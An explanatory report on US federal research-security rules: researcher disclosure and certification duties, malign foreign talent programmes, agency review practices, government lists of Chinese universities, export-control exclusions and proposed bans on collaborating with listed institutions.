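An applicant starts with two forms that most agencies now share. The biographical sketch covers her posts and affiliations. In the statement of "current and pending support", she must list all foreign and domestic funding for her research, as well as in-kind support such as laboratory space. She must also disclose any contract with a foreign talent programme. These disclosure duties last throughout the award.

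The certification requirement applies to "covered individuals". Under the CHIPS and Science Act, these are people who contribute substantively to a project and whom the agency designates as covered. In practice they are usually the senior/key personnel in the proposal, so a graduate student who runs the experiments may not have to sign a certification.

A government working group published drafts of the forms in August 2022 and finished them late in 2023. By February 2026 the NSF, NIH, NASA and the Defense, Energy and Agriculture Departments all used them, according to *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), a running summary from the Association of American Universities (AAU). *Research Security* (2026), a January audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that university officials and others said disclosure had become clearer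 and less of a burden as a result. The audit is otherwise fairly critical of the agencies.

The NSF's wider grant rules are less settled. In January 2026 it postponed a new edition of its grant guide, so applicants kept using the 24-1 edition with supplements, according to Health Research, Inc.'s *NSF Policy Notice* (2026). The NSF aims to issue a replacement in early to mid-fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

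### Training and the SECURE Center

Section 10634 of the Act, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires covered individuals to certify that they completed research-security training within the year before they applied. Their employers must also certify that they completed it. Congress gave the agencies until August 2023 to set this up, but none of the six large funders met that deadline.

| Agency | Training required from | Who must take it |
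|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 1 May 2025 | Principal investigators, co-investigators of that rank, project managers |
| NSF | 10 October 2025 | Senior/key personnel |
| Agriculture Department | 31 December 2025 | Everyone the grant holder employs on the award |
| NIH | Late May 2026 | Senior/key personnel |
| NASA | 5 August 2026 | Principal investigators and their co-leads, and co-investigators giving 10% or more of their time |
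| Defense Department | No requirement issued by early 2026 | – |

The NSF date comes from the agency's own notice, and Stanford's *Research Security Training* gives the same date, but AAU gives 2 December. The gap in the last row is based on Iowa State University's *Fulfilling the Requirements of NSPM-33 and the CHIPS and Science Act*, which also says the Defense Department will probably accept the existing course.

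That course comes from the SECURE Center, which originated in section 10338, where Congress told the NSF to hire an independent organisation as a clearing house on security threats to research. In July 2024 the NSF committed $67 million over five years to set it up. Its members are universities, non-profit institutes and smaller companies, and their fees are eventually supposed to replace the federal money. Most of its statutory work is advice and training, but it must also study patterns of risk and help members identify "bad actors". The other five agencies in the table have all accepted its condensed module, so a researcher who applies to several of them doesn't have to take a separate course for each.

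### The talent-programme certificate

Section 10631 required OSTP, the White House science office, to write uniform guidelines on foreign talent programmes within 180 days. OSTP published them in February 2024, a year late. The section bars employees of funding agencies from joining any foreign talent programme, but allows a professor with a federal grant to join one if she discloses it and the programme is not "malign".

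Section 10632 of the CHIPS and Science Act requires each covered individual to certify, with the proposal and every year during the award, that they are not a party to a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. The researcher's university must certify that the researcher knows the rule and has complied. By February 2026 the NSF, NIH and the Defense, Energy and Agriculture Departments all required the certification. A university that discovers during a Defense Department project that someone on it is in such a programme has five days to report it, according to COGR's *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025).

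Section 10638 of the CHIPS and Science Act sets two tests for a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". First, it must be a "program, position, or activity that includes compensation in the form of cash" or other benefits, such as research funding, free foreign travel, honorific titles and career advancement, in exchange for at least one of nine things. These include handing over unpublished information without authority, having to recruit others into the program, having to hide the arrangement from the researcher's employer or funder, being unable to leave except in extraordinary circumstances, and taking on a conflict of commitment that breaches the terms of the researcher's grant. Second, the sponsor must be China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or an entity based in one of them, or an institution or program on the Defense Department's Section 1286 list.

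Suppose a materials scientist in Ohio with an NSF grant takes a summer post at a university in Nanjing. It pays her $15,000 plus air fares, she can resign at any time, her own university has approved it, and she lists it on her disclosure forms. The pay and the sponsor both fit the definition of a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, but her obligations do not, provided the post is compatible with the terms of her grant. She can therefore truthfully certify that she is not in such a programme. If the contract also requires her to recruit two doctoral students a year into the same scheme, the programme is malign, even if she discloses the clause and never recruits anybody. The same contract from a university in Zurich would generally be acceptable, because Switzerland is not a country of concern.

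That last answer depends on how one reads the "and" in the statute, which says that a malign programme "means" the first part "and" the second. GAO and the University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* both take this to mean that a programme must satisfy both parts. But the first part refers to any foreign country, and a cautious compliance officer could read the two parts as two kinds of malign programme, which would make the Zurich contract malign too. *HR 7686*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in 2024, would have removed the doubt by adding "of concern" after "foreign country" and deleting the separate part about sponsors.

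According to the University of Arkansas' *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, the federal guidelines exempt some honours from the rules, allowing a researcher to accept an award that enhances the prestige of her funding agency, such as a Nobel Prize.

### The university's own security programme

NSPM-33 also requires any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research support to run a research-security programme. Under the January 2022 guidance, the programme must include cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research-security training that covers insider threats, and export-control training where appropriate. In its July 2024 guidelines, OSTP (2024) told agencies to require each of these institutions to certify that it "has established and operates a research security program". The travel component includes a trip-reporting system and periodic training for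 covered individuals who go abroad.

OSTP gave the agencies six months to submit plans and up to six more to put their policies into effect, after which universities would have no more than 18 months to comply. On that timetable the last universities would have certified by January 2027, but the agencies have fallen well behind. UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies* told staff that NIH had planned to require certification with applications from 25 January 2026, but NIH withdrew the requirement on 29 September 2025. In February 2026 AAU was still waiting for the agencies' certification rules and for final standards on cybersecurity and travel. In October 2026, almost six years after NSPM-33, NIH was still working on the matter with other agencies.

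A university funded by many agencies may eventually have to certify the same programme several times. JD Supra's legal note *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* says that each agency sets its own policy and starts its own 18-month compliance period. It also warns of liability under the False Claims Act.

### Foreign money and Confucius Institutes

Two sections of the Act apply only to the NSF and concern the university as a whole. Section 10339B requires universities with NSF funding to report each year any current support worth $50,000 or more from a source associated with a country of concern. Gifts and contracts count, including those that go through the university's foundation. The first reports were due on 31 July 2024, with a one-time extension to 3 September.

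The NSF can ask for the underlying contracts. It can cut, suspend or end an award if the university fails to keep or produce its records, or if the NSF's chief of research security decides that the disclosures "indicate a threat to research security", in the words of the U.S. Code. A university can therefore file a complete and accurate report and still lose funding because of its contents. Congress did not list acceptable donors, and the section does not define a threat.

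Section 10339A bars the NSF from funding any university that has a contract with a Confucius Institute, a centre for Chinese language and culture that American and Chinese universities set up jointly with Chinese government money. Student aid may continue. The NSF can grant a waiver, after consulting the National Academies, if the contract protects academic freedom, bars the application of foreign law on campus, gives the American university full managerial control of the institute and separates the institute from the university's own Chinese courses.

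The limit applied by law from the fiscal year that began in October 2024. In a notice to grant holders, the NSF said its prohibition took effect on 10 October 2025. The section expires on 9 August 2027 unless Congress renews it, so the NSF's policy may last less than two years.

### What the agencies check

Disclosure forms rely on the honesty of the people who sign them, and agencies differ greatly in how closely they check. The Energy Department assesses the risk of a funding call before publishing it, reviews proposals before choosing among them, and keeps reviewing projects afterwards. The Defense Department and the NSF compare proposals with public and commercial data. NASA and NIH look into a project when someone reports a suspicion or they develop one themselves.

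The NSF's version is the TRUST framework (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency), announced in June 2024. The NSF planned three phases, starting with a pilot on quantum-related proposals in fiscal year 2025. Security staff analyse a proposal alongside other data and flag possible concerns. They may ask the university for more information, and then a team of five or six people from across the NSF decides whether the project needs a plan to reduce the risk. The plan might require extra certificates or training, restrict travel, or remove a researcher from the project. The team weighs any tie to a Chinese university, and its decision can depend on the project's subject.

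Case-by-case review lets agencies distinguish between two physicists who have the same Chinese co-author but may pose very different risks. It also gives officials a lot of discretion. GAO found that the NSF had not written down its risk factors, its risk levels, when it would act or what rights applicants had. NSF officials said they were handling such cases ad hoc until they had learned more from the pilot. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and NIH have written processes that use factors such as foreign funding and affiliations to decide whether to require mitigation, recommend it or take no action.

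GAO recommended that the NSF at least write down an interim process, and the NSF replied that it would consider this for the second phase. The NSF has since proposed replacing some of this judgement with a ban on work with listed institutions. The proposal was still a draft on 4 December 2026, when *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the agency had dropped some of its most controversial ideas.

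NIH has the longest record of cases, and GAO audited it separately. GAO's *Research Security*, published in October 2026, reports that NIH has met 14 of the 15 federal requirements it examined, all except the certificate for university security programmes. This score measures whether NIH has put the rules in place, and is a poor guide to whether NIH catches people who break them. NIH generally does not check disclosures against outside sources unless it receives an allegation. It does not ask for all past affiliations, and it asks about a foreign component only if a significant part of the project takes place abroad. GAO objects that foreign interference often involves information that a researcher has left out.

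From 2017 to 2025 NIH received 697 allegations, found disclosure violations in 264 cases, and recorded some action by itself or the institution in 223 of those. These figures cover only people who had already been reported, so they can't be used to estimate how many researchers conceal a foreign post. Of the 273 cases in which NIH had contacted an institution, about half began inside NIH, 31 per cent with a disclosure by the institution and 19 per cent with the FBI (NIH 2026). GAO found that the institutions' own reports generally led to the finding of a violation, while the other sources had more mixed results. University compliance offices are evidently a useful source, and they find cases that NIH's current methods might miss.

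Institutions' disclosure requirements used to be much weaker. The health department's inspector general surveyed 617 institutions with NIH grants between October 2020 and January 2021. The Washington Times (2022) reported that 69 per cent of those examined did not require their scientists to disclose every kind of foreign interest and support that the rules covered. The survey predates the common forms, so it helps explain why the government wanted them but cannot show how well they work. It also makes scientists' omissions from that period harder to interpret, since many worked for institutions that did not ask for all the required information.

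The only recent count of flags across several agencies covers proposals from small companies, which are screened under a separate law. Five agencies flagged more than 1,700 possible foreign risks in over 28,000 proposals in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026). That is about one flag for every 16 proposals, though a flag is only a reason to look further.

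NIH also no longer lets an American grant holder pass funds on to a foreign partner. Instead, it gives the partner a separate award linked to the American one, so that NIH can track the spending itself. NIH's chief integrity officer described the change at a House hearing, which GovCIO Media covered in *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

### What follows from an error

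If a researcher has properly disclosed a financial interest in a Chinese company, the funding agency may ask her to reduce it, change the research plan or leave the project. Failing to disclose it is a violation, for which the agency can remove her, end the grant, or begin proceedings to suspend or debar her from federal funding. If the omission looks intentional, the agency may refer her to its inspector general or to law enforcement.

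Institutions can also face penalties. NIH's June 2026 report links to a settlement in which the Cleveland Clinic agreed to pay more than $7 million over allegations of undisclosed foreign funding.

Section 10633 gives the accused some protection. An agency must prove an allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not. This standard is far lower than the one prosecutors failed to meet in Hu's case. The agency must also let people comment, rebut and appeal before it takes final action, but the U.S. Code requires this only "as practicable".

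The university usually responds on the scientist's behalf, as in the NIH inquiries. People GAO interviewed said institutions may put their relationship with the funder ahead of the researcher's defence. NIH officials said researchers could use the agency's appeals process on their own, but none ever had. One interviewee said universities' internal appeals often fail because the accused can't get enough information to dispute the charge.

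NIH, NASA and the NSF have published how they handle violations. In December 2020, GAO asked the Defense and Energy Departments to do the same. Both agreed, but neither had finished by August 2025.

### How far the safeguards reach

Section 10632 protects some international collaboration. An agency's policy on malign talent programmes may not prohibit a researcher from giving scholarly talks or publishing on scientific information that is not otherwise controlled, advising a foreign student enrolled at a university, or writing that student a recommendation on request. It also may not bar participation in international conferences, exchanges and research projects that, in the wording of the U.S. Code, "involve open and reciprocal exchange of scientific information". Agency heads can add other activities to this protected list.

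This protection limits only the policies that agencies adopt under that subsection, which concern malign talent programmes. It does not obviously constrain an agency that restricts joint work under some other power, as the NSF now proposes to do. It also does not cover activity "funded, organized, or managed" by a university or talent programme on the Section 1286 list.

A conference hosted by a listed university clearly falls outside the protection, and an open conference in Singapore that happens to include its professors clearly falls inside. The text doesn't make clear whether a joint paper is protected. Because the listed university pays its professor's salary, one could argue that it funded her share of the work, but one could also argue that paying a salary is different from funding a project.

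Section 10637 of the CHIPS and Science Act forbids agencies to single people out, stigmatise them or treat them worse because of their race, ethnicity or national origin when applying the Act's research-security provisions. NSPM-33 also directs agencies to respect civil rights. Neither forbids an agency to treat researchers differently because of where they work or who pays them. A rule about employees of a Chinese university can therefore satisfy section 10637 on its face even if most of the people it affects are Chinese.

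In its January audit, GAO examined whether the agencies could show that they were obeying section 10637. It covered the five agencies that supply over 94 per cent of federal research funding to outside institutions, and none had assessed whether its safeguards worked. Only NIH had usable data on race. GAO analysed 657 allegations from 2017 to 2024, of which 570 involved China. Most of the cases involved Asian researchers, and racial differences in who was investigated remained significant after GAO adjusted for citizenship and year. The share of cases that ended in a serious violation did not differ significantly by race.

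GAO saw no sign of discrimination in these outcomes, which is somewhat reassuring. If NIH had pursued Asian scientists on thinner evidence, more of their cases should have proved unsubstantiated, as Kim found among people charged with economic espionage. But in GAO's data, "no violation" means that NIH chose not to contact the institution. The test therefore relies on NIH's decisions about whom to pursue, which critics suspect of bias.

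Even this test is impossible at the other four agencies, which either don't collect such data or can't link it to their reviews, and have no plans to use it. GAO recommended that all five agencies assess their safeguards. NIH and NASA agreed, the NSF said it would consider the idea, and the Defense Department did not comment. The Energy Department refused, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination.

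## How Chinese universities are put on government lists and what listing forbids

Several rules in the CHIPS and Science Act depend on whether a Chinese university is on a government list. The Commerce, Defense and Treasury Departments each keep their own lists for different purposes, and a university can be on one department's list but not the others.

The lists are all meant to let the government target dangerous organisations and leave the rest of its trade with China alone, as Lowe explains in *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking*, a paper for the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. Lowe complains that the departments built their lists with little coordination, so a name on one list has usually had no effect under another. Four of the lists matter most to universities.

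| | Entity List | Section 1286 list | Section 1260H list | SDN list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of four or five departments | Defense Department | Defense Department | Treasury |
| Target | Foreign organisations and people of any kind | Academic and research institutions | Chinese military companies operating in the United States | Anyone who fits a sanctions programme |
| Public reasons | A short statement | None for individual institutions | General criteria, such as ties to named Chinese agencies | Usually a press release |
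| Way off | Written request and a unanimous vote | None set out in the published list | Removal by the department, or a lawsuit | Petition to Treasury, or a lawsuit |
| Main effect | Licence needed to supply controlled items | No Defense Department money for joint fundamental research | No direct Defense Department contracts | Frozen assets and a ban on almost all dealings |

### How names get on and off the Entity List

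The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, maintains the Entity List. The bureau says that under its regulations, officials can list a party only if they have reason to believe it is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses "a significant risk" of becoming involved. Officials therefore don't have to show that a university broke a law or has already done anything harmful.

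The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, makes the listing decisions. Commerce chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy Departments are members, and Treasury joins where appropriate. Any member may propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a name and a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. Those rules were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*.

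When four departments vote, three can list a university over the objection of the fourth, but removing it requires a unanimous vote. A department that loses a vote can take the dispute to a more senior committee, then to a review board and finally to the president. The university can't use this process, but it may ask in writing to be removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) spelled out that right in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. If the request is denied, the university can't appeal within the Commerce Department, and the 2018 export-control statute exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review.

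The committee also reviews the whole list every year, but the unanimity rule still applies. A university that has given up military work would have to satisfy the Defense Department as well as Commerce, and the public explanation for its listing may be only a sentence or two long, which gives it little to respond to.

### Why a joint paper does not need an export licence

Suppose an engineer in Michigan wants to write a paper on heat-resistant alloys with a colleague at Beihang University, which is on the Entity List. The listing creates a licence requirement for exports to Beihang, but only for "items" covered by the Export Administration Regulations, which are goods, software and technology (the know-how to develop, produce or use something). She therefore has to check whether anything she plans to send is such an item.

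The paper itself is generally not restricted. The exclusion for fundamental research in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* applies because the researcher intends to publish the results. A second exclusion, for published information, also covers a manuscript that an author sends to co-authors or journal editors in order to make the work public, and material for researchers doing fundamental research and organisers of open conferences.

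The draft, its measurements and the e-mails about them are therefore outside the regulations. Beihang's listing adds a licence requirement only to things the regulations already cover, so it adds none here. This is true even if the alloys could one day be used in a jet engine, though separate rules govern technical data about weapons.

A researcher loses the fundamental research exclusion for as long as a sponsor can veto publication of her results. She keeps it if the sponsor only delays the paper briefly to protect a patent or to check that she hasn't revealed confidential information the sponsor gave her. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team.

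That last condition may apply to federal grants that forbid work with listed universities such as Beihang, but such a grant need not turn the rest of the project into controlled technology. The regulations count a restriction on the participation of "non-U.S. citizens or other categories of persons" as a national-security control, and employees of listed universities are arguably such a category. But government-funded research keeps its exclusion if the researchers obey the control and remain free to publish.

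### What the export rules do cover

The engineer would need to be much more careful about sending her colleague a furnace sensor, because the exclusions cover only information and software. Many Entity List entries apply to everything subject to the regulations, including ordinary goods that anyone else in China could buy without a licence. The entry also covers transfers inside China. If she sends the sensor to an unlisted university in Shanghai and a professor there passes it on to Beihang, the transfer to Beihang also needs a licence.

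Losing commercial software can hurt a listed university more than losing equipment. In 2020, after the Harbin Institute of Technology was added to the Entity List, the maker of MATLAB, a program engineers use for calculations and simulations, cut off the university's access. Harbin's engineers could still publish with Americans, but they had lost a standard engineering tool.

Unpublished know-how can also need a licence. The exclusion for fundamental research covers a project's results, but not controlled technology supplied to make the project possible. If a turbine manufacturer gave the engineer a confidential coating process, she could share any results from using it that she intended to publish, but not necessarily the process itself. An entry on the list therefore affects the help co-authors give each other more than the papers they write.

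The same distinction applies to deemed exports inside an American laboratory. A COGR handout on the regulations as they stood in 2001 lists conversation and visual inspection of equipment among the ways a foreign citizen can receive controlled technology. A Chinese doctoral student could therefore join the alloy project and see all its publishable results without a licence, but might need one to read the manufacturer's instructions.

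The lists apply to institutions, but whether sharing technology with someone counts as a deemed export depends on that person's citizenship and immigration status. Sharing it with a Chinese student may therefore require a licence even if she has never worked for a listed university, but not if she is a permanent resident of the United States. A visiting scholar still on Beihang's payroll raises both problems, because sharing technology with her may also mean sharing it with Beihang. Most students are unaffected because a large part of academic research is fundamental research, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* acknowledge.

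Universities are sometimes stricter than the regulations. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells its research administrators that the exclusion does not cover work outside the United States or collaborations with prohibited parties. The Commerce regulation has neither exception, though the rules for weapons technology do limit their version of the exclusion to American institutions. A compliance office may prefer one cautious answer for every case, but a professor who follows it could drop a paper she was free to write.

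That caution makes more sense for the SDN list, which Treasury's sanctions office maintains. Americans may not do business with anyone on it or provide them services, even if no technology is transferred. The underlying law exempts information, but Treasury's regulations have usually limited that exemption to existing works. An American can therefore safely read a blocked institute's papers but may need a licence to write a new one with its staff. Treasury has blocked Russian and Iranian institutions, including Skoltech in Moscow, but has mostly left Chinese universities to the other lists.

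In September 2025 Commerce adopted an "Affiliates Rule", which extended its export restrictions to foreign organisations at least half owned by parties on the Entity List, a related list of military end users, or the SDN list. The rule could cover a company that a listed university controls, even if the company itself is not on any list. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, Commerce suspended the rule for a year.

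### The two Defense Department lists

Congress wrote Section 1286 in 2018 to protect defence research at universities, and AIP reported that the following year's defence law required the Department of Defense to keep a list of risky institutions. In 2020 Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, proposed a deadline for publishing the list. The House Armed Services Committee (2020) summarised his amendment as covering Chinese and Russian institutions with "a history of improper technology transfer and other malign behavior". The first public list, for fiscal year 2022, described the listed institutions as "confirmed as engaging in problematic activity", as quoted in OpenSanctions' *Section 1286 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*.

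The current edition is the *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, which the Department of War (the Defense Department's new official name) released in July 2026. It consists of a short introduction, a table of institutions and a table of talent programmes. The document gives each institution's name and country, but no reason for including it and no way to contest the listing. The department has promised to update the list at least once a year.

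Universities use the list to screen partners, so its names need to be accurate, but the department was careless with some of them. The document misspells Hangzhou Dianzi University and Xi'an Jiaotong University, and it prints the Chinese words for "institution code" where the Chinese name of the Air Force Command College should be. These errors don't show whether the intelligence behind the entries is sound, but they raise doubts about the final check.

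The list is more seriously ambiguous about the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation with more than a hundred institutes. It names the Academy "and select affiliates", followed by ten of them, including the Institute of Physics and the Institute of Computing Technology. An American with a co-author at an unlisted institute could conclude that the Academy's own entry covers everyone it employs, or that the department deliberately selected only those ten institutes.

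At first, a Section 1286 listing was mostly a warning. Since fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, it has also barred the Defense Department from funding fundamental research that involves collaborating with a listed institution or using its equipment. Congress allowed case-by-case waivers in the national interest. The list's legal effect is almost the reverse of the Entity List's. If a university is only on the Section 1286 list, an American company can still sell it ordinary laboratory supplies, but a physicist can't use a Defense Department grant to write a paper with its staff without a waiver. The physicist could still use private money, unless another rule prohibited it.

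Section 1260H of the defence law for fiscal year 2021 requires the Department of Defense to identify "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company qualifies if it has certain ties to the Chinese armed forces or security services, or if the department considers it a contributor to military-civil fusion. It must also do business, for example as a manufacturer or exporter, so the definition would usually fit a university poorly.

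These criteria can still cover a lot of Chinese industry, including electric-car makers that don't make weapons. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026), grounds for listing include affiliation with agencies such as SASTIND, the defence-industry regulator, and help from state programmes for promising small companies.

On 8 June 2026 the department added 65 entities, including Alibaba, Baidu, the car maker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. It removed ten others because they no longer met the requirement of operating in the United States, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military* (2026). The department had published a similar list in February but withdrew it within an hour without explanation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to target Chinese businesses.

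Since 30 June 2026, a Section 1260H listing has barred a company from direct contracts with the Defense Department. A wider ban on the department buying the company's products through third parties begins a year later. The listing does not impose a general ban on Americans dealing with the company. Listed companies can sue, but WilmerHale notes that the department has so far successfully defended its listings because judges generally defer to it.

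The list affects universities mainly through their industrial partners, such as a professor's co-author at Baidu. It also includes some research organisations that belong to arms manufacturers, such as the Chinese Academy of Ordnance Science. Funding agencies have begun to copy several lists into their own collaboration bans, so a company's listing can also restrict which scientists may work together.

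### From missile research to Fudan

The US Commerce Department created the Entity List in 1997 to warn about organisations involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction. In 2001 it added Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University, two of the Seven Sons of National Defence. Both had long trained engineers for China's aerospace and arms industries. In 2020 it added a third, the Harbin Institute of Technology, which it accused of seeking American technology for missile programmes.

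Commerce also used a milder tool, the Unverified List, on some universities with much weaker military ties. It added Renmin and Tongji Universities in April 2019, according to ChinaFile's *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation* (2019). The list covers recipients whose use of American goods officials have been unable to check. Listing brings extra paperwork and is not a finding of misconduct, but ChinaFile expected it to make American universities more cautious about their Chinese partners.

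The Section 1286 list also broadened over time. It started with the Seven Sons, a few military academies, and some Russian and Iranian institutions, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and security risks. Updates then added dozens of service academies and defence laboratories. The second edition appeared in July 2024, and in 2025 the department began adding civilian universities. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Kharon that governments tend to start with targets that are easy to justify and then broaden their restrictions.

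On 23 July 2026 the department added Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University to its list. The University of Illinois told its researchers that Hangzhou Dianzi University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also new to the list. Frontado (2026) reported in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities* that the list now had 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China.

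Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are among China's best general universities, with strong medical schools and large science faculties. The Defense Department stated that all 130 institutions on its list had engaged in activities that made the misappropriation of American-funded research more likely, but it did not say what Fudan had done. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, went further, saying that every institution on the list had "demonstrated problematic behavior" and that in many cases the department had documented the diversion of American research funding, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He did not identify those cases, which presumably do not include every institution.

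On 29 July, the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the allegations against the universities groundless smears and demanded fair treatment for them, according to *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. The ministry offered no specific rebuttal, since it had no specific accusation to answer. It promised "necessary measures" to protect the universities but named none.

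### Civilian universities that do defence work

Kharon has published more evidence against two of the newly listed universities than the department has. It reported that a national laboratory inside Shanghai Jiao Tong's School of Materials Science and Engineering had worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, while keeping research ties with American universities and companies. At least five of the university's schools held licences for military-quality research and products.

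Fudan University's School of Microelectronics names military-civil fusion among its guiding goals. The university also has ties to Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company whose customers include the People's Liberation Army. The US Commerce Department put that company on the Entity List in September 2025 for acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation.

If Kharon is right, "civilian" is a poor description of parts of both universities. An American materials scientist might reasonably want to avoid a department that contains a missile laboratory, even if her co-author there works on hip implants. The laboratory and the co-author's group may share instruments, students and a dean, and she cannot check what they exchange.

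But most of this evidence shows that the universities work for the Chinese military, not that they misuse American research. Many American universities do defence work too. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department, and that isn't evidence that MIT's biologists steal their foreign partners' results. Frontado says Section 1286 can cover links to a foreign military as well as improper transfers, so the department may have had enough evidence to list both universities. But it has offered no evidence specific to either university for its stronger public claim about misappropriation.

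The department could also have listed only part of Shanghai Jiao Tong. The same document lists a laboratory for processing spectral images at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, a laboratory for lightweight materials at Central South University, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, but none of those three universities as a whole. Listing only Shanghai Jiao Tong's hypersonics laboratory would not have affected the university's cancer researchers.

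Officials can fairly reply that if only a laboratory is listed, a university can rename it or move its staff to another. Listing the whole institution prevents this and spares American compliance officers from working out who belongs to which laboratory. It also puts pressure on university leaders, who can decide whether to keep military work on campus. That pressure would work better if the department told them what they had to change.

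Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called the July additions a "watershed moment" in China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). He thought Washington was becoming less willing to distinguish elite civilian universities from defence schools. Timothy Heath, a former China analyst for RAND and the American military, told Kharon that the department had recognised how deeply civilian universities and the armed forces now cooperate. The two largely agree about what the department is doing, but disagree about whether the military work is widespread enough to justify treating a university as one unit. The public evidence mostly concerns engineering and microelectronics, so it can't settle that question for a whole university.

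On 14 October 2026, Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, asked the department to add 58 universities, 62 laboratories and 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Adding all of them would more than double the list. His request for particular Academy institutes suggests that he does not think the Academy's existing entry covers them.

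Moolenaar's letter cites documented military research and procurement to support the nominations, but for the universities it stresses that SASTIND formally co-administers or jointly supports them. This is a real tie to the defence industry and much easier to verify than a secret transfer of technology. But it reflects how China governs its universities, so it would apply equally to a weapons laboratory and a history department on the same campus.

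## Bans on using federal grants to work with listed institutions

If the Defense Department adds the universities Moolenaar wants on its list, American researchers with defence grants will need a waiver to keep working with them on those grants. The department at first treated a tie to a listed institution as one risk among several, and later as a reason to refuse money. In 2026 other funders began to copy the ban and extended it to institutions on lists that officials wrote to control exports, purchasing and payments.

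### The Defense Department's ban

In June 2023 the Defense Department published a decision matrix for fundamental research proposals. After reviewers had judged the science, programme staff checked the senior/key personnel for talent-programme contracts, funding from countries of concern, patents filed there, and links to listed organisations. They then used the matrix to rate how serious their findings were. In mild cases they could suggest a precaution such as extra training, but in serious ones they had to require a remedy, such as the scientist giving up a Chinese post. A link to a listed institution such as Beihang University counted heavily against an applicant, but staff could still fund the proposal if the applicant addressed that link.

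In the defence law for fiscal year 2025, Congress replaced part of this judgement with a ban on funding joint research with Section 1286 institutions, and gave the Defense Department until the following fiscal year to apply it. Lawmakers revisited the ban in the defence law for fiscal 2026 but left out a much broader bill, the SAFE Research Act. AIP reported that the bill would have denied federal grants to researchers and institutions with loosely defined affiliations with "hostile foreign entities".

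The department issued its own memorandum on the subject in January 2026. By July, the NSF was describing the department's approach as dealing with entities on "U.S. restricted party lists" in general. If that description is accurate, the department now considers far more than the Section 1286 list.

On 17 August 2026, less than four weeks after listing Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, the department also ordered 30 American universities to audit their existing links with listed institutions. On 19 October it announced that more than 80 collaborations had ended. If all of them were at those 30 universities, the average was about three each, a small number for large research institutions.

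It is hard to tell how many of the 80 were illegal. The total probably includes both legal and illegal work, because a university that has just received such an order from one of its main funders has good reason to drop a legal partnership that would look bad in a congressional report.

### What the NSF's letter would forbid

The Defense Department's ban applies only to defence funding. The NSF funds basic research across most of the sciences, so a similar ban there would affect many more people whose work has nothing to do with weapons. The NSF announced its plan for such a ban on 8 July 2026 in Dear Colleague Letter 26-022, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*.

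In the letter, the NSF concluded that mitigation "is not sufficient" for projects that involve restricted entities, meaning the organisations on the government lists in the letter's appendix. This was a sharp change from the TRUST framework of case-by-case review, which Rebecca Keiser, then the NSF's chief of research security and now its chief of staff, had introduced two years earlier. Mervis (2026), in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, recalled her warning that the country could not lead the world in science if it was "fixated on achieving zero risk".

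The letter contains two prohibitions, which apply to different groups. Under the first, the NSF will not fund universities and other organisations "if the purpose is to conduct research in collaboration with restricted entities" or with their employees. Read literally, this covers a grant for a joint laboratory with Beihang, but not a grant to study soil bacteria during which someone consults a Beihang chemist.

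The other prohibition is stricter and applies to senior/key personnel. They may not collaborate with a restricted entity or its employees on research their award pays for, whatever the purpose of the grant. During the award, they also may not hold a position at a restricted entity or receive research support from one, even if the position is unrelated to the NSF project.

| What a senior researcher with an NSF grant might do | Under the letter |
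|---|---|
| Write up the NSF-funded research with a Beihang professor | Forbidden |
| Write a paper with the same professor on a separate, privately funded project | Allowed |
| Hold a visiting post at Beihang | Forbidden until the award ends |
| Accept Beihang's money for an unrelated project | Forbidden until the award ends |

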